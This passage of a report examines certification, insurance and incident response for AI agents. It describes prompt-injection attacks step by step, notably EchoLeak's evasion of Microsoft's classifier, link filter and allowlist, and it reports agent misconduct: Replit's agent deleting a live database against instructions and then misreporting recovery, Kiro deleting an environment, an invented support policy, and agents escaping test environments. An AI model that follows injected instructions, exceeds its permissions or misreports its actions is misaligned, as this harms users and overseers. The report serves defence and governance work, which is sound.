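According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC first helps a company fix any gaps between its practices and the standard. It then attacks the agent in production, looking for hallucinations, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful output. A separate audit firm examines the company's evidence. Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited, collects the evidence and writes the report, while AIUC does the technical tests and issues the certificate. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers a similar audit of policies and processes.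 Sensiba (2026), which announced its full accreditation in November, says auditors also review production code, configuration and logs.

Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports more than 5,000 test scenarios, many of them variants of the same attack. A certificate lasts a year, but AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. If the shop from earlier changes its refunds agent once a month, AIUC would test it about once every three changes, while an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor visits once a year. AIUC also revises the standard each quarter, and in January 2026 it added controls for voice agents.

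Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, found no published procedure for handling an agent that fails a quarterly test, so customers can't assume that an agent with a valid certificate passed its latest test. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser advises customers to request the latest results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking a certificate chooses which agent, tools and data to include. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the shop could leave out its refunds agent.

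AIUC has no list price. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kvist confirmed that prices range from five to six figures a year, depending on the product and its risks. The agent's developer pays.

The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get a certificate. The coding tool Cursor had one by August 2026, along with certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 and information security, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026). BlackLine, which sells accounting software, followed in November, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*. Mindgard also names Cisco and JPMorgan Chase as early adopters, but it describes them as helping to write the standard, not as passing its tests.

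Accountants may soon bring the certificate to more companies. The AICPA, the American accountants' association, governs SOC 2, a widely used audit of a service provider's general controls. In October it began offering a combined review with AIUC, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched STAR for AI in October 2025. Its requirements come from the alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which has 243 control objectives in 18 domains, according to the security firm Coalfire. A revised version followed in June 2026. The matrix covers AI services in general, not only agents.

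Level 1 is a self-assessment. The company answers a questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, about how it implements the controls, and the alliance publishes the result in a register. Software checks the answers of companies that want an extra badge, Valid-AI-ted. In the older version for cloud services, members of the alliance could resubmit their answers without limit and non-members up to ten times, according to Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025). If the AI version works the same way, a company can rewrite its answers until they pass, without any outsider having to look at the agent.

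Level 2 involves an outside auditor. At first it required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a completed questionnaire, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. The alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* says companies can now also build on an information security certificate or a SOC 2 audit. It lists no price, but the underlying audit probably accounts for much of the cost. Microsoft and the customer service company Zendesk were the first to reach Level 2, in November 2025 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025).

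STAR for AI requires companies to test their systems for reliability but sets no minimum score, according to Trout and colleagues. Customers also need to know which level a company holds, because Level 1 shows only that the company has described its controls, while Level 2 shows that an auditor has checked them.

### One invented promise under four standards

Trout and colleagues' July 2026 paper on insuring agents compares these two certificates with ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI framework. It uses the example of hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact. For instance, the shop's agent might tell a customer that she has 90 days to return a lamp when the limit is 30. Air Canada's chatbot made a similar mistake when it invented a refund policy.

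The table runs from the most abstract treatment of this risk to the most prescriptive. The last column applies each standard to the shop.

| Standard | Treatment of hallucination | What the shop would do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No mention; a general control on verification and validation (6.2.4) | Define and document its own checks |
| STAR for AI | No specific control; a general control on validating output (AIS-09) | Check the agent's answers by a method it chooses |
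| NIST's AI framework, with the Generative AI Profile | Names the risk, as "confabulation", and recommends safeguards | Consider the recommendations, all of them voluntary |
| AIUC-1 | Dedicated controls, such as D001 | Install safeguards, such as a filter that compares answers with the shop's documents, and pass outside tests |

How the standards rank depends on the risk. Trout and colleagues rate the technical guidance in STAR for AI as deeper overall than NIST's, but because STAR for AI focuses on cybersecurity, it has little guidance on false answers.

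Prescriptive rules also have drawbacks. Trout and colleagues describe AIUC-1 as more rigid and burdensome than ISO/IEC 42001, and "something of a moving target". A required safeguard can miss the cause of a problem. If the shop's website still shows an old 90-day limit, a filter that compares the agent's answer with the website will approve an answer that repeats that limit.

The comparison has a clear tie to one of the issuers, AIUC. Four of the listed authors work there, including Trout, Kvist and Dattani, although the paper's disclosure mentions only three. The second author, Sanmi Koyejo, is at Stanford, whose trustworthy AI lab helped develop AIUC-1, according to Sensiba. Others work for insurers or the insurance broker Aon, which could gain from a larger market. No author lists an affiliation with ISO, NIST or the Cloud Security Alliance, though the alliance also helped develop AIUC-1.

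AIUC tried to limit bias in the comparison by applying the same criteria to all four standards and including the disadvantages of its own, AIUC-1. Co-authors from outside AIUC reviewed the comparison for accuracy and fairness. The choice of criteria and example is a bigger concern than the descriptions, which readers can check against the published standards. One criterion is whether a certificate depends on test scores, and only AIUC-1 meets it. An example about cloud security would have favoured STAR for AI, because AIUC-1 has no controls for the cloud and model providers that an agent relies on.

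### From a test to a premium

AIUC's business follows a cycle that insurers have used before. A standard sets out the precautions a company must take. An audit checks them and estimates the remaining risk. The insurer bases its price on that estimate, so safer companies pay less. When customers make claims, the insurer learns which precautions failed, and the standard can be corrected.

Trout and colleagues' main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which American property insurers founded in 1894 to deal with electrical fires. In 1995 it investigated a device that cuts the power when a wire begins to arc. It issued a standard for the device in 1996, and the US electrical code required the device from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Other improvements in wiring and appliances may explain part of this fall.

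Trout and colleagues give a formula for the price of agent insurance. It multiplies the cost of an incident by its probability and by how much the company uses the agent. It then adjusts for the system, the industry and the chance of many customers claiming at once, and adds a profit margin. They recommend using red-teaming to estimate the worst damage, and tests under normal conditions to estimate how often ordinary failures occur.

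The following premium covers leaks of customer data by the shop's refunds agent. All the numbers are invented.

| Input | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emails a year | 180,000 | |
| Emails that contain a serious attack | 1 in 18,000 | 10 attacks a year |
| Attacks that succeed in tests | 25 of 5,000 (0.5%) | 0.05 leaks a year |
| Cost of one leak | $100,000 | $5,000 expected loss |
| System: narrow permissions | × 0.8 | $4,000 |
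| Industry: retail | × 1.0 | $4,000 |
| Chance of many claims at once | × 1.5 | $6,000 |
| Margin of 25%, including running costs | ÷ 0.75 | $8,000 premium |

If the shop improves its defences and halves the number of successful attacks, the premium falls to $4,000. AIUC wants to create this incentive, and has promised that the cost and availability of cover depend directly on audit results (Insurance Journal, 2025).

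Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. For a small company the incentive is weak, because a certificate costs at least $10,000 a year and it would save only $4,000 on insurance. At a 25% discount, a $10,000 certificate pays for itself only if the premium would otherwise be at least $40,000. Most companies that buy a certificate at these prices probably want it to win customers.

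Cyber insurance offers some evidence for the loop. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers' security requirements could explain the difference, but so could their practice of turning away careless applicants. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt cyber insurers make their customers safer.

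### Where the loop breaks

**Few recorded losses.** Insurers can set car premiums from records of millions of past accidents, but they have no such record for agents. Trout and colleagues note that public incident databases rarely include the cost in dollars. Dattani said in the interview that companies tend to write off their smaller losses, so insurers never see them.

AIUC uses test results in place of past claims. Tests can estimate how often an attack succeeds, but not how often attackers will try. The shop's figure of ten attacks a year therefore has to come from another source. If the true figure is 100, the premium should be $80,000, however carefully AIUC tested the agent.

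Insurance claims take time to arrive, and by then the company may have replaced the model that caused them. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double twelve times in the four years between the first study of the arc-detecting device and its addition to the electrical code. Quarterly tests and revisions make AIUC-1 far quicker to adapt than older standards, but its writers still have to guess which new precautions matter before there are any claims to learn from.

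**Losses that strike many customers at once.** Insurance works best when one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold more than 80% of the market for companies' access to models, according to Trout and colleagues, so a flaw in one model could affect thousands of agents. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops like this one and collects $8 million a year. In a normal year it might pay 40 claims totaling $4 million. If a flaw in a shared model causes leaks at 400 shops, it owes $40 million, or five years of premiums.

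Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by the underlying model, including its hallucinations. This protects the insurer but could remove much of the coverage customers want. The policy AIUC arranged for ElevenLabs in February 2026 covers financial losses from hallucination as well as data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). An insurer using the exclusion would have to determine whether a false answer came from the model or from how the company set it up, which Trout and colleagues concede is often impossible without proper logs.

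**Exclusions in ordinary policies.** Most existing business policies don't mention AI, so an agent's mistakes may fall under them even though the insurer never priced the risk. Insurers call this "silent coverage", and many are now ending it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, an industry body unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO/IEC 42001. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. Regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

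The standard exclusion defines generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content, which includes both a program that drafts advertisements and an agent that pays refunds. A company that never bought special cover could discover after an incident that it is not insured for the loss. An insurer that excludes all these losses also stops collecting claims data on them, so standards are corrected more slowly.

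Some insurers are instead adding cover for AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September, as part of a wider programme that began in June (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). Trout and colleagues report that specialist policies offered up to $50 million of cover by July, and they expect the largest companies to need ten to a hundred times as much.

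### Who loses money when a certificate is wrong

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. The companies it judges pay for the certificates, so it has a reason to let them pass. It also helps them fix gaps before it tests the results. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certification bodies forbid a similar combination of advice and certification, because an adviser who fails a client is admitting that the advice didn't work.

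Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and many highly rated bonds turned out to be bad. Kvist replies that the rating agencies had no direct financial stake in being right, whereas AIUC has one through insurance, since certifying dangerous agents will lead to claims.

But insurers, not AIUC, pay the claims. Dattani said in the interview that AIUC would act as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. AIUC's pay depends on the insurers' profit from the policies. Mindgard also describes AIUC as working with a licensed insurer, and mentions reports that Beazley is one such partner.

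A bad certificate can therefore reduce AIUC's income, but AIUC loses much less than the insurer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the shop pays $50,000 for its certificate and $8,000 for insurance, and AIUC earns a 20% commission of $1,600 on the insurance. If the agent leaks customer data, the insurer pays $100,000. AIUC might lose its $1,600 but would keep the $50,000 certificate fee. The commission matters more for a bank with a $1 million premium, where AIUC would have $200,000 at stake.

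Kvist adds that large losses would make insurers stop working with AIUC and put it out of business. This threat is real, but serious claims may take years to appear, and the rating agencies also had reputations to lose.

The insurer has a stronger reason to be strict because it pays for the agent's mistakes. It can demand the full test results, repeat some of the tests and refuse to cover an agent that AIUC has passed. But AIUC sells certificates and insurance separately, so an agent can be certified without an insurer checking it or standing to lose money if it is unsafe.

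STAR for AI has a milder version of the problem. The Cloud Security Alliance writes the controls and runs the register, but it doesn't arrange insurance as part of the programme. Outside auditors do the Level 2 assessments, though the companies they assess still choose and pay them.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals that would let AI developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them, and recommends mandatory insurance instead. If the law required insurance for agents like the shop's, an insurer would have money at stake in each one. But insurers would then have to set premiums for many more agents while still short of data, and a flaw in a shared model could lead to even more claims at once.

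## Whether the standards address the failures that occur

Hundreds of reports now describe agents' failures, though insurers have few records of what those failures cost. The reports allow a rough test of whether the recommended controls would have prevented the failures. In the best-known cases, a suitable control usually existed beforehand, but the company hadn't applied it or had applied it incompletely. The standards focus most on attackers who hide instructions in data, but such attacks caused only a small part of the harm in one recent collection of incidents.

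### What incident catalogues show

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) covers 199 incidents, 63 from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Two people read a summary of each report and chose the root cause that fitted best. The most common was "untrusted instruction", the cause behind prompt injection, with 82 incidents (41%).

The mix of causes changes when we count only incidents that did harm outside the laboratory. Of the 199 incidents, 72 did such harm. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 28 came from vendors' own evaluations, and 10 were attack campaigns against agents. The leading causes of the 72 harmful incidents were a wrong target (23), unchecked authority (21), goal overreach (10) and disregard of instructions (7). These four causes account for 61 incidents, and each incident has only one root cause, so untrusted instructions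 caused at most 11 of the 72. At least 71 of the 82 prompt injection cases therefore did no recorded harm outside the laboratory.

Perhaps researchers find these weaknesses before criminals do, or criminals still have easier ways to steal data. But companies may also fail to notice the thefts. An owner soon discovers that an agent has deleted a database, but theft is harder to notice because the original data stays in place. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent in which a hidden instruction in an email made the agent send out data from the inbox. The agent sent the data from the provider's servers, so the victim's own security software might have had no record of it. Data loss made up 32 of the 72 harmful incidents and data disclosure only 10, perhaps partly because data loss is easier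 to notice.

Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. The share without an attacker grew from 21% to 57%. The increase doesn't show that agents became less reliable, because nobody knows how many more of them companies were using. One of the researchers checked the root-cause labels of 30 incidents and agreed with all of them, but that doesn't rule out errors in up to about 10% of the full set.

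*The Agent Incident Registry* is larger, and all 451 of its records within the scope of OWASP's agent list fit at least one of the list's ten entries. This is good evidence that OWASP hasn't missed an obvious kind of security incident, but it doesn't show that the list's remedies work. A "research demo" can also affect real people. In one from the registry, an attacker's code ran on the machines of 16 users who hadn't consented.

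Some reported incidents may not have happened. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a 25 September story in The Record about growing doubts that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian Medicare portal.

### Five incidents and the controls that applied

A single well-documented incident can't show how common a failure is, but it does allow a closer look at the controls.

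| Incident | Control that applied | Known at the time? | Would it have sufficed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Stop answers that draw on outside email from contacting outside addresses | Yes, as a general principle | Probably, for this attack |
| OpenClaw exposures, 2026 | A working login; checks on add-ons | Yes | The login would have; the checks only in part |
| Replit, July 2025 | Separate the live database from the one used for development | Yes | Yes, for the live data |
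| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Narrow permissions; approval by a second person | Yes | Probably |
| Cursor's support agent, April 2025 | Check answers against the company's real policies | Yes | Only if unsupported answers went to a person |

**EchoLeak** is the most instructive case because the attack got past all of Microsoft's several defences. The security company Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes it step by step. The attacker emails an employee instructions worded like an ordinary request to a colleague. Later the employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files. Copilot follows the hidden instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the details to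 the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites from which images could load. The researchers found a wording that the classifier missed, a link format that the filter didn't recognise, and a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list that would fetch other addresses on request.

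Layers of defence are worth having because they slow attackers down, but multiplying their failure rates overstates the protection they give. If three defences each stopped 90% of attacks at random, only one attack in 1,000 would get through. Real attacks aren't random, because attackers can work on one defence at a time until they find a gap, and then use the same gap again.

Reddy and Gujral match each step of the attack to controls in NIST's SP 800-53, including least privilege (AC-6), information flow control (AC-4) and boundary protection (SC-7). Microsoft had some version of several of these controls, so an auditor using the catalogue might have passed the product. OWASP had not yet published its list for agents, but its list for language model applications already ranked prompt injection first. Published guidance therefore covered the risk and the general remedies, but the weakness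 was in the details of Microsoft's controls.

Among other measures, Reddy and Gujral propose marking outside text so that the model doesn't treat it as instructions, which depends on the model following the marks. They also propose access rules based on the source of each piece of data, which the data labels in the runtime specifications could support. A fixed rule that an answer drawing on outside email can't contact any outside address would probably have stopped EchoLeak whatever the model did. It would also have broken some legitimate answers, such as a summary of a customer's email that includes the customer's link.

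Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before it was announced publicly in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but its score in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5, below the critical threshold, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

**OpenClaw** took much less ingenuity to attack. It runs on a user's own computer, where it can read files, send messages and run commands. In January 2026, security researchers found hundreds of its control panels reachable from the internet. Some had no working login, so a stranger could read private conversations and API keys. Koi Security, which sells software for checking add-ons, then examined 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public marketplace and reported that 341, about one in eight, were malicious.

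Requiring a login, one of the oldest controls in computing, would have closed the open panels. OWASP had warned about poisoned components a month earlier. Checks on add-ons would have caught many of the malicious ones but not all, because an add-on can consist of plain-language instructions that look harmless until an agent follows them. The harder problem is that an employee can install OpenClaw on a work computer without telling anyone, which keeps it off the company's list of agents.

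**Replit and Kiro** are coding agents that each deleted something important with no attacker involved. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent and had repeatedly told it not to make changes without his permission. It deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore it. His freeze on changes existed only as an instruction to the model. Software engineers have long kept live data separate from the copy they experiment on, and Replit announced after the incident that it would do this automatically. That separation would have saved the live data, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from giving a false account.

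The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's Kiro agent had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in December. Engineers had let the agent make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon blamed the engineer's broader-than-expected permissions and denied that the agent's autonomy was at fault. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer this explanation, but the two explanations are compatible, since the agent made a bad choice and the permissions let it take effect. Kiro normally requires approval before it acts, and Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems.

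In both cases, the company failed to apply least privilege, a principle found in almost every document discussed so far. Both companies could have known about the principle without a standard written specifically for agents.

**Cursor's support agent** invented a company policy in April 2025. A fault was logging some customers out when they switched machines, and the AI agent answering support emails told them the logouts were due to a new policy allowing one device per subscription. Some customers cancelled before a co-founder, Michael Truell, apologised. Air Canada's chatbot had already made the risk of such false answers well known, and NIST had named it in the Generative AI Profile in 2024.

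Cursor's documents may have contained nothing about device limits, so a document filter, one of the safeguards under AIUC-1, might have found no contradiction. In that case, the filter would have needed to send any unsupported statement about policy to a person, which catches more errors but gives people more emails to read.

### What attack experiments add

Experiments, unlike incident reports, can measure how often a defence fails, but their results go out of date quickly because attackers learn. NIST's institute for AI safety showed this in January 2025 using AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent reads email, uses a bank account or books travel while exposed to hidden text meant to redirect it. Against an agent running on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Red-teamers then wrote new attacks for that model, and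 the best worked 81% of the time.

The agent was the same in both tests, so a company that had seen only the 11% result would have badly underestimated its exposure. When the testers tried each attack 25 times instead of once, as an attacker could by sending 25 emails, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

The model in that test is long out of date, but later work has found the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers behind ShadowLeak reported that it worked every time in repeated tests. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (July 2026) presented an attack on Anthropic and OpenAI agents that were doing defensive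 security work. The attack turned the agents against their own user and made them run the attacker's code. This proof of concept shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against a company with well-configured agents.

A certificate based on a fixed set of attacks therefore has limited value a few months later. AIUC's quarterly tests are better in this respect than a yearly audit, but only if the testers write new attacks for the agent they are testing. A customer reading a test report should also check how many attempts the testers made.

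### Agents that fail together

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in records of several agents working on shared tasks, mostly programming and mathematics. The failures fall into three groups. Some come from the design of the system, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Others come from poor coordination, as when one agent ignores what another has told it. The rest come from weak checking of the finished work. All three groups were common, and none of the failures involved an attacker.

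These failures resemble those of a badly organised office. The researchers improved results by rewriting the agents' roles and adding a final check, but many failures remained. The kinds of failure probably carry over to agents in companies, but the proportions may not, because the systems studied were research projects.

The standards do little to address failures that involve several agents. OWASP's entry on cascading failures covers errors that spread, and Berkeley's profile recommends testing agents as a group. But nobody has turned "give each agent a clear role and a condition for stopping" into a control that an auditor can check. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a Harvard analysis in which the leading under-regulated risk of agents is a related problem, the spread of accountability across several agents. When Priya's agent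 passes an invoice to the accounting firm's agent and the wrong supplier gets paid, each company can blame the other.

### Whether adopting a standard reduces failures

A trial comparing similar agents with and without a standard's controls would give the most direct evidence. Microsoft's internal test of its toolkit is the closest so far, but it has the weaknesses described earlier.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) tests CaMeL, a system that resembles the runtime specifications. CaMeL takes its plan only from the user's request, so text that the agent reads later can't add steps. It also tracks where data came from and checks each tool call against rules. On AgentDojo, it completed 77% of tasks with a guarantee against the attacks it was designed for, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Completing fewer tasks may be acceptable for an agent with access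 to the payroll but not for one that sorts newsletters.

Neither experiment tested a whole standard, and there seems to be no published trial of the OWASP list, ISO/IEC 42001 or either ACS that measured failures before and after adoption. The work involved can't be the main obstacle. If an agent handles 2% of its refunds wrongly, a company would need about 2,300 refunds with a set of controls and as many without to find out whether the controls halve that rate. The shop's agent handles 500 refunds a day, so it would supply them in under ten days. Someone would have to check every refund by hand and simulate rare attacks, but several companies could easily share the work. Standards bodies could require such trials before publishing their next versions.

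Surveys are a much weaker substitute. SailPoint, which sells software for managing identities and access, commissioned a 2025 survey of 353 IT professionals, and 80% of them reported that their company's agents had taken unintended actions. The figure appears often in advertisements for security products. An unintended action could be anything from opening an unneeded file to sending customer records to a stranger, and the survey measured whether companies had ever had one, not how often. People who have had trouble with agents may also be more likely to answer a survey about their risks. The results support only the conclusion that unintended actions are common enough for most of these respondents to have heard of one at their company.

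### Which causes the standards cover

Failures have roughly four causes: outside attacks, unreliability, poor organisation, and agent actions that nobody instructed. The table matches these causes to the 72 harmful incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. The match is approximate because the researchers used their own labels.

| Cause | Nearest labels among the 72 | Where the standards help | What is missing |
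|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attack | Untrusted instruction: 11 at most | OWASP, MITRE and NIST lists; policy checks; agent identity | Tests that adapt as attackers do |
| Plain unreliability | Wrong target: 23 | AIUC-1's tests; spending caps; general testing controls | Agreed limits on error rates |
| Poor organisation | Unchecked authority: 21 | ISO/IEC 42001; least privilege; narrow tokens | Evidence that companies apply them |
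| Uninstructed action | Goal overreach and disregard of instructions: 17 | Berkeley's profile; part of OWASP's list; the federal practices described below | Reliable ways to detect it early |

The standards cover attacks in by far the most detail. They also cover poor organisation well, but the Kiro and OpenClaw cases show that companies with able engineers still leave permissions too broad and systems exposed. Another document is unlikely to change that.

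The standards cover unreliability least. An agent can delete the wrong folder while holding a valid access token and without breaking any rule about hostile text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites an evaluation in which leading models followed safety constraints in fewer than 60% of tasks when they had tools, a much lower rate than without tools. A newer model may do better, but few of the standards would require a company to test whether it does.

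Most real cases have more than one cause. Lemkin's agent disregarded an instruction, misjudged the situation and had access to a database it shouldn't have touched. The access was the only one of these problems that he or Replit could have fixed in an afternoon. Narrow permissions limit the damage from all four causes, even when nobody has identified which one is responsible, so a company with little time should probably start there.

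### What the US government calls a control incident

Actions that agents take without instruction drew official attention after several disclosures in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI reported that agents had got out of test environments and affected outside systems. Anthropic's account, dated 30 July, covered three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, and *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) mentions a fourth that came to light later. The UK's AI Security Institute published a report on an incident in its own testing. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* finds the categories in NIST's frameworks useful but argues that tests of very capable agents need more operational detail, for example on the scope of a task and the channels between agents.

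In October, NIST, NSA and CISA responded with ten key practices. They define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, or the operator's ability to oversee it. The limits can be explicit, such as a written policy, or implicit. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't.

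"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. According to a footnote, an agent that acts on a prompt injection or a backdoor planted in the model has followed instructions, even though they came from the wrong person. The definition therefore excludes EchoLeak and OpenClaw's malicious add-ons. It fits the Replit deletion well, but probably doesn't cover Cursor's invented policy, since a false answer broke no limit on what the agent could do. The definition also covers actions other than hacking, such as unauthorised financial transactions, which the agencies give as an example. It would apply if the shop's agent began to refund customers who hadn't asked for money.

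The two kinds of event should be kept separate because they require different responses. After an injection, the company needs to find the attacker's message and block others like it. An uninstructed action involves no such message, and the same agent may repeat it on input that contains no attack. Security teams also have established procedures for attacks but few for an agent that exceeds its task.

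At first, nobody knows which kind of event it is. Suppose the shop finds 40 unexplained refunds. A hidden instruction in an email could have caused them, and the company has to read through the agent's inputs before it can rule that out. For the first hours, the company has to respond the same way whether or not that was the cause.

NSA (2026) blurred the distinction further in its press release, which describes control incidents as significant actions "outside of the user's intent" with real-world impacts. That description covers a leak of customer data caused by prompt injection but not a breach that stays inside a laboratory. The document's definition excludes the leak and includes the breach. A company that counts its control incidents should use the document's definition and record injections separately.

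### The ten practices

The practices follow five stages. The right-hand column shows what they might mean for the shop's refunds agent, although the agencies had much more powerful systems in mind.

| Stage | Practices | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Limit the agent to two tools and rehearse switching it off |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and protecting the monitors | Raise an alarm at 30 refunds an hour, and make sure the agent can't change the threshold |
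| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Stopping the activity | Save the emails and logs, then remove the payment tool |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before a restart | Repeat the failed situation in a test before payments resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Tell the customers whose accounts the agent touched |

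Much of the first practice is ordinary security. Operators should give agents only the access they need, state the limits of the task clearly, and build a way to stop the agents quickly. Other parts, such as watching for ways an agent could copy a model's weights, make sense only for developers.

In a recommendation unusual for an official security document, NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Conventional access control assumes that a legitimate user mostly stays within the rules and that a misconfiguration may go unnoticed for years. An agent that tries many ways to finish a task is likely to find it, so the same mistake is more serious when an agent has access than when an employee does.

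The agencies also recommend limiting network access to a list of approved addresses where possible and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. This is sound advice, but the EchoLeak attack sent data out through an approved Microsoft service. An operator should therefore check what each approved address can be made to fetch or forward. Monitoring matters because the list will have gaps.

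For the second practice, operators should define how to score an incident's severity, run drills, set up a channel for outside reports, and work with independent auditors and evaluators. The drills are cheap and would suit almost any company. Wiggers's exercise of revoking an agent's access mid-task could serve as one.

Even notifying the government is voluntary. The agencies don't claim to have tested the standards, and it is too early to know whether organisations that follow them have fewer incidents.

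### What the workshop found

NIST had taken a broader approach in May, when it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. The workshop report, IR 8621, came out on 2 November. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. This scope includes all of the incidents above, even those that the October definition leaves out.

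The report identifies future work but doesn't set out a procedure. NIST's guide to cybersecurity incidents, SP 800-61, needs an update for AI. Companies need better ways to monitor systems, collect evidence and share information about incidents. They also need to know who does what, because a model's developer, the company that deploys the agent and the person who uses it may each hold part of the evidence. If the shop's agent pays 40 strange refunds, the shop has the emails and the payment log, but perhaps only the model's supplier knows that it changed the model on Sunday night.

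Japan's AI Safety Institute reached a similar view of SP 800-61, arguing that such frameworks don't adequately deal with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe or abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. A company that can't tell how far an incident has spread may shut down far more than it needs to. The institute therefore proposes judging systems by how well people can observe and contain them.

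A company doesn't have to wait for the new guide. Saul (2026), who runs the team at AWS that helps customers with security incidents, recommends four preparations:

- List every identity that belongs to software, including API keys and tokens for delegation.
- Map where data enters and leaves the system.
- Write down how the system fails and what a gradual decline looks like.
- Decide in advance which parts it can isolate without stopping the business, and what doing nothing would cost.

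The last of these would have helped in most of the cases above. An employee who finds strange refunds at two in the morning shouldn't have to work out alone whether switching off the agent will also stop the shop's deliveries.

### Whether the practices neglect victims

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the October practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed. He co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident response services to potential victims, so he gains if they feel unprepared. His complaint still deserves an answer, because an agent can harm an organisation that has never bought, tested or heard of it.

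One reply is that the agencies wrote mainly for the developers and testers of highly capable agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) adds that the practices especially concern models that are not yet released or have reduced safeguards, which few ordinary companies have. A guide for developers and testers doesn't need to tell victims how to deal with the harm, and the practices do give victims some attention through the channel for outside reports and the practice on coordinating with affected parties.

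The reply is weaker than it looks, partly because the NSA "strongly" encourages all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices. The agencies therefore can't easily excuse the document's gaps by saying that it is for a few developers. Coordination also depends on the developer knowing that it has caused harm and to whom, and choosing to call. The victim may notice first, and will see only an intruder.

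The victim of a breach by an agent needs different instructions. A readiness check from SANS, a security training organisation, includes a useful question about whether your response plan covers whom to call, what to request and what you owe your customers if a vendor's internal test breaches your systems. Most plans are written for criminal intruders, who will not respond to the victim. Here the intruder's operator is a known company with detailed logs of everything the agent did, and the victim should request those logs at once, before they are automatically deleted. A one-page annex to the practices could include this advice and a contact at each major developer.

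## How voluntary standards meet law

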